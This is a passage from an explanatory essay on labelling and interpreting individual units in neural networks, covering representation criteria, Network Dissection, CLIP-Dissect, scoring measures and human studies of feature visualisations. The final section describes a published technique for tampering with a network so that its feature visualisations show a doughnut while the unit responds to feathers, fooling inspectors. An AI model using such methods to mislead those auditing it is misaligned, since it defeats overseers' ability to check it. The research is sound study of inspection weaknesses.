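Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas from this debate into tests for neural networks. Her examples are language models, and she usually considers a whole list of activations at once, but a single unit can serve as a very short list. She proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the inputs in a given task:

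1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

To test for information, a researcher trains a probe, a classifier that receives only the activations and has to predict the property. If it succeeds on inputs that were not in its training data, the activations carry information about the property. The quantity behind the test is mutual information:

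I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the property and h is the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property when the activations are unknown, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy can't be smaller than H(Z | h), so the activations must carry at least H(Z) minus that cross-entropy in information about the property.

In the first 1,000 pictures, the uncertainty about whether a picture shows a boat is 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the unit fires reduces this by 0.39 bits, and reduces the uncertainty about water by the same amount. In the enlarged dataset, the uncertainty is 0.52 bits for each, and knowing whether the unit fires reduces it by 0.42 bits for water and 0.27 bits for boats. So the unit still carries a good deal of information about boats, although it fires for almost no boats that aren't on water.

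The use criterion is more demanding. Harding's test is to change the activations so that probes become less certain about one property while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same, and then see whether the network's output gets worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a 99% probability and "are" 1%. If the researcher has removed information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the change has disturbed something else.

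To test whether a model misrepresents something, Harding proposes shifting its activations towards the correct representation. She imagines that BERT, a language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone attributes the error to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher would shift the activations until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the explanation is right, BERT should then assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

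*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the criteria to a network that implements a known computation, which could include checking whether two faces show the same expression. The network's activations satisfy the information and use criteria. According to the paper, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents its inputs when it treats two different ones as the same, and this misrepresentation may help explain the wrong output.

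*Representation in large language models* (2025) makes two objections to Harding's criteria. First, they tie representation to a task, so a claim about what some activations represent in one task doesn't automatically carry over to another, and explanations become less general. Second, they shouldn't include misrepresentation, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. The first objection matters for units because a label like "water" is normally meant to hold whether the network is sorting ships or beaches. The second seems less damaging, because without some idea of error we couldn't distinguish a water unit that responds to a tarpaulin by mistake from a unit for water and tarpaulins.

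But the criteria alone don't determine which of those descriptions is correct. If lowering the unit's activation for the tarpaulin picture removes a mistaken "ship" output, we can say either that the unit misrepresented the tarpaulin as water or that it correctly represented a blue textured area and later layers produced the wrong output from it. Harding acknowledges that her criteria offer little guidance on how to assign a unit a single definite content.

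### What more inputs can settle

The first 1,000 pictures left the choice between "boat" and "water" underdetermined, and 40 more were enough to decide it. Indeterminacy is different, because no further input would help. Millikan and Neander agree that a pellet can set off the frog's tongue but disagree about whether that is an error, and more trials with pellets would not resolve their disagreement.

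The four claims about a unit differ in how definite their answers are. We can check a correlation claim by counting, once we have fixed the pictures, the threshold and what counts as water. A peak claim also has a definite answer, although nobody may be able to search enough pictures to find it. For a use claim, experiments that change the unit's activation can show what the later layers do in response, but they may not settle whether those layers use the activation as a sign of water or of a blue textured area.

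Claims about a unit's function are the most vulnerable to competing explanations. Suppose that boats and water always appeared together in the network's training photographs. Testing the unit on pictures of empty seas would still show that it responds to water. But a unit for boats might have reduced the training error just as much, so training did nothing to favour one over the other. A follower of Neander could answer that this unit's weights pick up ripples and not hulls, so it helped by responding to ripples. A follower of Millikan could answer that responding to ripples helped only because they appeared with boats. Both accounts of the training are true. Harding also allows that if two properties are correlated in the training data and researchers can't alter the information about one without altering the other, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

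No picture could separate "three-sided figure" from "figure with three corners", so for a unit that responds to triangles, choosing between these labels is only a matter of wording. But showing that two labels are equivalent in this way takes an argument, because a failed attempt to tell them apart may only mean that nobody has thought of the right picture. For example, "boat" and "water" can seem inseparable if every boat in the test pictures is on water, but a picture of a boat on a trailer separates them.

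## Why labelling methods give one unit several descriptions

A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to water can test this with a new picture, such as one of an empty sea. Labelling software usually uses a fixed set of pictures and a fixed list of candidate labels. It scores each candidate by how well it matches the unit's activations and chooses the one with the highest score. The chosen label can change with the pictures, the list, the range of activations counted and the scoring formula.

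### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, published the original version of the procedure that later gave unit 150 the label "airplane". They started with Broden, a collection of pictures with annotations for nearly 1,200 concepts, most of them down to the pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. The software then labels each unit in five steps:

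1. It runs every picture through the network and records the unit's activation at each position.
2. It finds the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. It enlarges each grid of activations to the size of the picture and marks the pixels where the activation reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. It compares M with a mask L for each concept, which contains the pixels that show the concept.
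5. It gives the unit the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. A perfect match scores 1. A unit can score above 0.04 for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues kept only the top one, so readers can't tell from the label how close the other scores were.

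A score of 0.04 requires little overlap. Two masks of equal size reach it if they share just under 8% of their pixels. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and says that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. It adds that only a small fraction of units pass, even in the network that did best. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of labelled units but leave the networks in the same order. That is a good defence for comparing networks, which was mostly their aim, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what one unit detects.

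The 0.5% threshold also limits how high a concept's IoU can be. If M contains 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 12.5% of all pixels, the IoU can't be higher than 0.5/12.5, or 0.04, even if every pixel in M shows the concept. A unit that responded only to sky might therefore never get the label "sky" if the pictures contained enough sky.

Still, the labels aren't arbitrary. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the top convolutional layer of a scene classifier and replaced them with random mixtures of one another. The mixtures preserve all the information in the layer, and suitably adjusting the next layer would keep the network's outputs exactly the same. But the software found 80% fewer distinct concepts among the mixtures. If it could find a plausible label for anything, it should have found as many concepts among the mixtures as among the original units.

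Bau and colleagues also showed people the image regions that activated each unit most and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested only units for which people had already agreed on a human-written label. In the top convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the software's labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human ones. In the lowest layer, the rates were 37% for the software and 82% for people. The software's rate was low there because Broden had too few names for simple colours and textures. Sometimes software and people gave the same unit different labels that both seemed reasonable. For one unit in the fourth layer, the software chose "crosswalk" and a person had written "horizontal lines".

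### Joining concepts together

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Network Dissection labels unit 106 of a scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of only 0.05. A ten-term formula that includes tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excludes football fields scores 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was just the closest single concept available. Another unit's formula is "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", so a researcher who called it a water detector would wrongly expect it to respond to a blue lagoon.

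The average IoU over all the units rose from 0.059 to 0.099 when formulas could have up to ten terms. Allowing longer formulas can never lower the best score, because the single concepts are still among the options. A higher IoU is therefore weak evidence that a longer formula describes the unit better.

Longer formulas are also hard to search. With the 1,105 concepts in this study and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion formulas of up to three terms, counting different orders separately. Mu and Andreas kept the ten best formulas at each length and extended only those. As *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, such a search may miss the best formula. Two programs that use the same pictures, concepts and score can then give a unit different descriptions only because one searched less thoroughly.

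Even a good formula may need a person to interpret it. The formula for one unit was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". Mu and Andreas decided that the unit detects vertical rails, a concept that Broden has no annotations for. They put 28 of the 128 units they inspected (22%) in this group, where the pictures have something in common that isn't obvious from the words. They judged that another 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Someone who missed the rails would have put the fire-escape unit in the second group, so the size of each group depends partly on how well the observer spots what pictures have in common.

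### Strong and weak activations

Suppose a picture shows a dog asleep on a sheepskin. The dog covers 100 pixels, and everything furry, including the dog, covers 300. A unit responds most strongly to the dog and more weakly to the rest of the fur.

| Threshold | Pixels in the unit's mask | IoU for "dog" | IoU for "fur" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80, all on the dog | 80/100 = 0.80 | 80/300 = 0.27 |
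| Low | 250, including the whole dog | 100/250 = 0.40 | 250/300 = 0.83 |

The best-scoring label changes from "dog" at the high threshold to "fur" at the low one, and each leads by a wide margin. If the mask spreads outwards from the dog as the threshold drops, the change happens when the mask reaches about 173 pixels. Both rows are correct, and they describe the same unchanged unit at different thresholds.

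La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found this effect in a trained scene classifier. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for the best three-concept formula for each. One unit's labels all concerned streets, in increasingly specific settings as the activations rose. Another unit's labels featured a windmill, a closet and an amusement park in different ranges. Weaker activations generally went with broad concepts such as buildings or sky, and stronger ones with particular objects. The weaker activations often surrounded the object that produced the strong ones.

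But a label isn't meaningful for every range. In the weakest range, 93% of the units got labels such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey". When La Rosa and colleagues ran the same procedure on untrained networks, whose weights are random, all five ranges got labels of this sort. They concluded that the search returns these default labels when the activations don't follow any concept. Yet the weakest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, and the strongest range had the lowest, 0.09. Large masks overlap a lot by chance, and a union of three common colours makes a very large mask. Comparing labels across ranges by IoU alone would therefore favour the default labels, which give no information about the unit.

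La Rosa and colleagues report that the network uses several ranges of activations in its decisions, not only the top 0.5%. A label based on the strongest activations may therefore be a good description of what activates the unit most, but it leaves out some of what later layers respond to.

### Which pictures and which words?

Broden was expensive to annotate, and its list of concepts is fixed. *CLIP-Dissect* avoids both problems with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP turns any picture or phrase into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the phrase suits the picture. The method has three steps:

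1. CLIP scores how well each candidate word suits each picture in the probing dataset.
2. The software runs the same pictures through the network under study and averages the unit's activations over all positions in each picture.
3. It picks the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across the pictures.

The averaging discards information about where in the picture the unit responded. In the picture of the dog and the sheepskin, Network Dissection can show whether the unit's strongest activations lie on the dog. CLIP-Dissect shows only that a picture matching both words activated the unit, so it needs other pictures to distinguish between the words.

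The pictures and the words are separate inputs, so researchers can change one and keep the other. The paper does this for the last layer of ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Each unit in that layer gives the score for one category, so the right label is the category's name. The last column of the table shows how close in meaning the chosen labels were, on average, to those names, as measured with a language model. A label identical to the category's name would score 1.

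| Pictures | Candidate words | Closeness to the right label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common English words | 0.37 |
| Broden | 20,000 common English words | 0.39 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet's category names | 0.97 |

Labels were most accurate when the pictures resembled the network's training data, with the word list held fixed. When the pictures were held fixed instead, the labels were nearly perfect if the list contained the right answers and much worse otherwise. Researchers who label a middle layer can't make sure the list contains the right answers, because they don't know which concepts belong on it.

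Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, that the sentences that most activated a unit could suggest one simple concept in one body of text and a different one in another. Each set of sentences looked convincing by itself. La Rosa and colleagues credit Ramaswamy and colleagues with observing that the labels for image networks depend on the annotated dataset used to produce them.

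A unit's label can also depend on how many pictures are used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran CLIP-Dissect on samples of 100 to 50,000 ImageNet pictures. One unit's labels included "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another's included "sculpture", "reptiles" and "python". They judged that the labels became more accurate as the samples grew.

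Some methods let users change the list of concepts. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model instead of people to mark where each concept appears, so adding a concept takes little work. After seeing the first labels, users can add or remove concepts and run the search again. Someone who noticed vertical rails, for example, could add them to the list. But two users with different hunches may end up with different labels for the same unit, and readers won't know why unless the users also publish their lists.

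### Choosing a formula for the score

A language model can write a unit's description without choosing from a list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used this method on units in language models in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. To score a description, they had a language model predict the unit's activation on each piece of a text from the description alone. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

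*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows that this procedure has the same structure as counting pixels. Both produce two columns of numbers with one row per input, which may be a picture, a pixel or a piece of a word. One column contains the unit's activations, and the other records how well the label fits each input. The score is calculated from the two columns. The paper describes evaluations from 19 studies in this way and compares 18 scoring measures, many of which researchers had chosen without giving a reason.

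The paper illustrates the difference between measures with six pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A "pets" unit fires for the dogs and the cat. Precision and recall are the same two shares as in the boat example, although the paper swaps their names.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
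| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a unit that responds to pets, the labels "pet" and "animal" have the same precision, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" have the same recall. Only IoU picks out "pet" as the right label. Zhou and colleagues showed people the pictures that activate a unit most and asked whether a label fit them. This method measures only precision, so a broad enough label will always do well.

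*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* turns this example into two checks. The missing labels test takes the right label for a unit and randomly deletes half of the cases where it applies, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of cases by adding random ones, which imitates a label that is too broad. Both changes make the label worse, so a sound measure should give it a lower score. The researchers ran the checks on eight sets of units in vision and language models, and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. The table gives the averages for real units.

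| Measure | What it captures | Score drops: missing labels | Score drops: extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of firing inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0% | Fails |
| Recall | Share of fitting inputs that make the unit fire | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs where label and firing agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC | How often the label fits a firing input better than a non-firing one | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
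| Mean difference | Average activation with the concept minus average without it | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| IoU | Overlap between firing and fitting inputs | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | How closely label and activation vary together | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Correlation, half the sample from the top | The same, on a selected sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |

Three other measures passed: cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and the F1-score, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Two gave inconclusive results. One was a form of weighted mutual information, and CLIP-Dissect uses a variant of it by default.

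Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit fires on 5 of 10,000 pictures and a label fits exactly those five, so its accuracy and IoU are both 1. If we add five wrong pictures to the label, its accuracy drops only to 0.9995, because the label still correctly excludes the other 9,990 pictures. Its IoU drops to 0.5.

The last row of the table concerns the method of Bills and colleagues. To save work, researchers who use it often test a description on a sample in which half the inputs activate the unit strongly. Correlation passes both checks on an ordinary random sample but fails on this one, because here it resembles precision. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, this explains why Huang and colleagues (2023) found low F1-scores for some descriptions that Bills and colleagues had scored very highly.

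Some researchers have a generative model draw pictures of a concept and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. They count all the photographs as negative examples, although some may show the concept too. They therefore need a measure that ignores missing positive labels, but such a measure can't detect a label that is too narrow.

The paper also tested whether the measures could identify the correct labels for units with known functions, such as those in a classifier's last layer. A score of 1 means that every correct unit-label pair ranked above every incorrect one. Correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. Correlation on the selected samples scored only 0.66.

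These results are good reasons not to use precision alone, but passing the checks is only a minimum requirement for a measure. The random deletions and additions might not resemble people's mistakes, although the researchers got essentially the same results when they replaced the random additions with real broader categories. A more serious limitation is that the checks depend on knowing which inputs count as firing. IoU passes both checks, yet it gave "dog" a higher score than "fur" at one threshold and a lower score at another.

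Correlation needs no threshold, but it doesn't settle that case, because it still returns one label for a unit that responds to two things in different degrees. Suppose the whole picture has 1,000 pixels, and the unit's activation is 10 on the dog, 5 on the rest of the fur and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation is then 0.80 with "dog" and 0.92 with "fur", so the label is "fur". If the activation on the rest of the fur is 2 instead of 5, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.72, and the label is "dog". The label therefore depends on how strongly the unit responds to each thing, which is an improvement over IoU, where it depends on a cut-off that somebody chose.

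A measure that works well in one method can work badly in another. Cosine similarity came second in the test on units with known functions, yet *CLIP-Dissect* reports that it performs poorly for choosing labels. The paper suggests that it gives too much weight to pictures that hardly activate the unit. Another reason may be that CLIP gives most words a score well above zero for most pictures. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* warns that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a unit's average activation, and a high average score for a label would distort it in the same way.

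### What the guarantees cover

Suppose that two researchers agree on the list, the threshold and the measure, but each has a different random sample of pictures. How much could their labels differ? Yan and colleagues answer this by treating labelling as machine learning in reverse. Training searches for a network that matches human labels, whereas labelling searches for a human label that matches a unit. This lets them adapt a standard result about learning from samples. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's score on the sample differs from its true score by more than a margin r. If the measure is accuracy, the margin is

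r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of pictures. It follows that the winner's true score is within 2r of the best true score on the list.

With 10,000 pictures, Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts and 95% confidence, 2r is 0.046. Using 20,000 words instead of those concepts raises it only to 0.052. For IoU, however, n includes only the pictures that make the unit fire or fit the label. If a unit fires on 500 of the 10,000 pictures, 2r can be as large as 0.21. That is too large to be useful for units like those in Mu and Andreas's study, whose best labels had an average IoU below 0.1. Network Dissection counts pixels, which are far more numerous, but the theorem requires independent samples and neighbouring pixels aren't independent.

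Accuracy converges fastest in the simulations of Yan and colleagues, but it fails both checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. When a concept is rare, nearly all the pictures are irrelevant to it, which makes accuracy easy to estimate but also means it barely changes when the label gets worse.

The theorem assumes that the list is finite and that the pictures are a random sample from the population of interest. It therefore applies to a label's performance on more pictures of the same kind. If that population contains only boats at sea, the theorem does not cover a boat on a trailer. It also compares the winning label only with others on the list, so "bullring" could still satisfy it.

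To measure stability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original one, picking pictures at random and allowing repeats, and labelled each unit again with each dataset. For ResNet-50, a unit's most common label appeared on average in 79% of the runs with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. The figures were 91% and 51% for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, and 28% and 54% for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network. Neither method was more stable on all three networks, and a label from a single run of Network Dissection on ConvNeXt would often change on a repeat run.

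Yan and colleagues suggest publishing a set of labels for each unit, adding the most frequent labels first until the set covers, say, 95 of the 100 runs. They also derive a lower bound on the probability that this set contains the right label. The bound assumes that the right label is among the candidates and that its true score is higher than every other candidate's by some fixed amount. Coextensive concepts have equal true scores, so the bound does not apply to disputes between them, which are some of the hardest.

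The proof also wrongly treats the 100 runs as independent trials, even though they all reuse the same original pictures. If those pictures are unrepresentative, the runs will tend to produce the same wrong labels, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Resampling is still a quick way to expose fragile labels. In a test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 runs took only about 30% longer than one. A label that keeps changing between runs should not appear in a paper as the unit's meaning, though a stable label may also be wrong.

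### Mistakes and different questions

Some disagreements between methods are errors. *CLIP-Dissect* compares its method with Network Dissection on 267 last-layer units of a scene classifier, using the same pictures and the same list of candidate names for both. CLIP-Dissect gave exactly the right name to 58% of the units and Network Dissection to 44%. The right name was always on the list, so the other labels were mistakes by that standard. Hidden units have no known correct name, but we can still recognise an error when a search misses a better formula, when a label also turns up in untrained networks, or when a broad label wins because the scoring ignored inputs that fit the label but did not activate the unit.

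The labels "dog" and "fur" can both be right for one unit, because "the strongest 0.5% of activations fall on dogs" and "most fur activates this unit at least weakly" can both be true. These claims seem to conflict only when each is shortened to a single word. The comparison of labelling methods in *LINE* suggests that this situation is likely to be common. Methods that locate concepts within a picture typically maximise IoU, which means they look for the concept whose outline best matches the unit's mask. Several methods that write free descriptions maximise the average activation, or its rank, on pictures of the proposed concept, which means they look for something that activates the unit strongly, even if many other things do so too. Two such methods could therefore both work perfectly and still give the same unit different labels.

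In 2026, Bouanani and colleagues labelled the same 200 units in two ways, first from the activating pictures alone and then from those pictures together with contrasting ones. Each method produced 600 labels, of which 390 were distinct with the first method and 529 with the second. For one unit, the labels changed from human activity in general to women only. The first method looks for what the activating pictures share, and the second for what sets them apart from similar ones, so we should expect the second to give narrower labels. The number of distinct labels doesn't show whether the narrower label is right. Pictures of men doing the same things would help test this, because "women only" is wrong if they activate the unit and "human activity" is too broad if they don't.

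Labelling software called one unit "crosswalk", while a person called it "horizontal lines". Both labels were meant to describe the unit's strongest activations, so we can't reconcile them by assigning them to different ranges of activation. They lead to different predictions about a picture of window blinds, which has horizontal lines but no crosswalk.

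## What people see in pictures of a unit

Rudin's objection, taken literally, is about the people who look at pictures of a unit and say what it responds to. Since 2020, researchers have tested whether different people see the same thing in a unit's pictures and whether they can then predict its activation on new ones. Some pictures are photographs from a probing dataset, and others are feature visualisations, synthetic images that an algorithm produces to activate the unit as strongly as possible.

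### How an algorithm draws a unit

Training changes a network's weights to suit a fixed set of pictures. Activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) writes the aim as

x* = arg max a(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation for the image x. For a channel, a(x) is usually the average over all positions. The algorithm typically starts with random noise and repeats one step:

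x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

The derivative ∂a/∂x gives, for every pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly. Each step changes all the pixels in the direction that raises the activation, and η sets the size of the step. This procedure, called gradient ascent, moves toward a picture where no small change would raise the activation further. A very different picture might activate the unit even more, so runs that start from different noise can produce different pictures.

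The results of the bare procedure look little like photographs. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) points out that nothing in it keeps the image realistic, and that extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns can produce high activations. Researchers therefore maximise

a(x) − λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. A common penalty is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so is large for speckled images. Many methods also shift and rotate the image slightly between steps, which discourages patterns that work only in one exact position.

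A penalty can also remove from the picture something the unit responds to. Suppose a unit's activation is 2B + 3S, where B is how blue the image is and S is how strong its fine ripples are, both from 0 to 1. Smooth blue has no total variation, so let the penalty equal S, with weight λ. With λ = 1, the algorithm maximises 2B + 2S and produces blue ripples. With λ = 4, it maximises 2B − S and produces plain blue. Anyone who saw only the second picture would label the unit "blue", although the ripples add more to its activation than the colour does.

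Different methods also produce visibly different pictures. *VITAL* (2025) compares several methods on last-layer units, whose categories are known. Most existing methods filled the image with highly repetitive patterns. DeepInversion's pictures were less repetitive but had irrelevant backgrounds, and blue and yellow patches dominated its picture of a dog. The paper's own method, which matches the statistics of the synthetic image to those of real images, gave cleaner pictures. But the more a method relies on real images, the harder it is to tell which parts of the pictured dog come from the unit and which come from the statistics of real images.

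### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such pictures help people. They ran two experiments on channels of InceptionV1, one with 10 participants and the other with 23. In the main task, participants saw nine images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to choose the one that activated it strongly.

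In the first experiment, participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. Without any reference images, they did little better than chance, which is 50%. They were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. They did only slightly better on channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference could have been chance.

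The pictures helped people predict a channel's responses, which suggests that labels are not purely subjective. But success at this task doesn't show that people agree on a label. Someone who thinks a channel detects dogs and someone who thinks it detects fur will both choose the sheepdog over the skyscraper. When Borowski and colleagues asked how intuitive the synthetic images seemed as explanations of particular photographs, the ratings varied greatly from person to person. The researchers also say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it.

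### Covering part of the picture

Photographs may not reveal whether a unit responds to dogs' eyes or to dogs' faces, because the two usually appear together. Advocates of feature visualisation claimed that synthetic images isolate the cause. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim with 323 crowd workers in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of averaged colour covering a different part. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

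Crowd workers chose the right copy 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic ones. Photographs, blurred photographs and mixtures of photographs and synthetic images helped about as much. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers. Someone who knew nothing about the unit could have scored 63% by always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible. The reference images therefore gave people a little information about what causes the unit to respond, and synthetic images had no advantage over the other kinds.

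This experiment also measured agreement directly, with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two people always gave the same answer, and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance. Average kappa was at most 0.40, which corresponds to the same answer in 70% of trials if both answers are equally common. Participants who saw synthetic images agreed relatively little with one another. The highest agreement was between participants and a program that predicts which parts of a photograph people look at, so some of the agreement between people may come from shared habits of looking rather than a shared understanding of the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a more favourable explanation, that the network has learned to respond to the same important regions that attract people's eyes.

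### Larger networks and harder questions

Networks larger than InceptionV1 (2014) might have units that are easier to interpret, because a network with more units might not need to use one unit for several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets had between about 1 million and 400 million pictures. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% on all nine networks. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, and synthetic images were again less helpful than photographs.

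The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by using photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the most extreme ones. The reference images stayed the same. Scores fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to chance when they were synthetic images. The activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, which suggests that the units were not responding to one thing at their peak and to something else just below it, a difference that would have made the harder task unfair. People had learned to recognise the pictures that activated a unit most strongly but knew much less about the rest of its behaviour.

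Even the scores on the easy task look inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task for two networks but replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the range. These carry almost no information about the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, presumably by using the weakly activating images to rule out one answer, which doesn't require knowing what the unit detects. Correcting for these baselines reverses a 2023 ranking, in which ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%, because the transformer's score is further above its baseline.

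Colin and colleagues therefore dropped the choice between two pictures. They asked people either to click on the part of a new photograph that would activate a feature or to describe the feature in their own words. They also replaced single units with the components of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active components from a large learned set. On a scale where random clicking scores 50, the six vision transformers they tested scored between 71 and 86. A network trained in the ordinary way on labelled categories scored highest, ahead of newer general-purpose networks of similar size.

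The written descriptions are the most direct evidence of how much an interpretation depends on the viewer. Colin and colleagues used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The typical score was 0.52 for the best network and 0.43 for the worst, DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled pictures. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, since "dog snout" and "muzzle" would also score below 1. But people were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they agreed least about them and located them least accurately. People's confidence that they understand a unit is therefore poor evidence that they do.

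Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address the old problem that texture and colour occur in the same places. They raised or lowered one component of a sparse autoencoder and decoded the result into an image to show what changed. They then tested how well GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model that accepts images, could use different kinds of evidence to predict which of two similar photographs activates the component more. Because the rater was a model, the results apply only indirectly to people. The table gives its accuracy for components from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2.

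| Evidence about the component | Bird photographs (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Strongly activating pictures | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus edited images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Strongly and weakly activating pictures | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All the pictures and edited images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Weakly activating pictures helped more than the edited images, and on ImageNet the edited images lowered this network's scores. The written descriptions did worst on the bird pictures, even though the same model had written them from strongly activating pictures. The pictures evidently contained something missing from the descriptions, so there is reason to keep a unit's pictures next to its label.

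### A feather unit with a picture of a doughnut

People can also read a picture correctly and still be wrong about the unit. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered InceptionV1 so that a unit responded to feathers in photographs while its feature visualisation showed a doughnut. They started with a feather unit F and a doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. They then added three units, which amount to

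B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a very large number. When the input is a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During activation maximisation E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The algorithm climbs towards a doughnut, although A ignores doughnuts in photographs.

The same trick can rearrange the pictures for the whole last layer, or replace them with the Mona Lisa. When the researchers manipulated every picture in that layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier, because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers added parts that stay at zero up to the highest activation photographs produce and take over above it. All 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 then had nearly identical pictures, and accuracy didn't change.

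Geirhos and colleagues accept that few networks will contain such a trap. It matters most to a regulator inspecting a company's network, since the company could have tampered with it. Looking at photographs that strongly activate the unit as well would expose the doughnut trick, but Geirhos and colleagues warn that people can manipulate those too.

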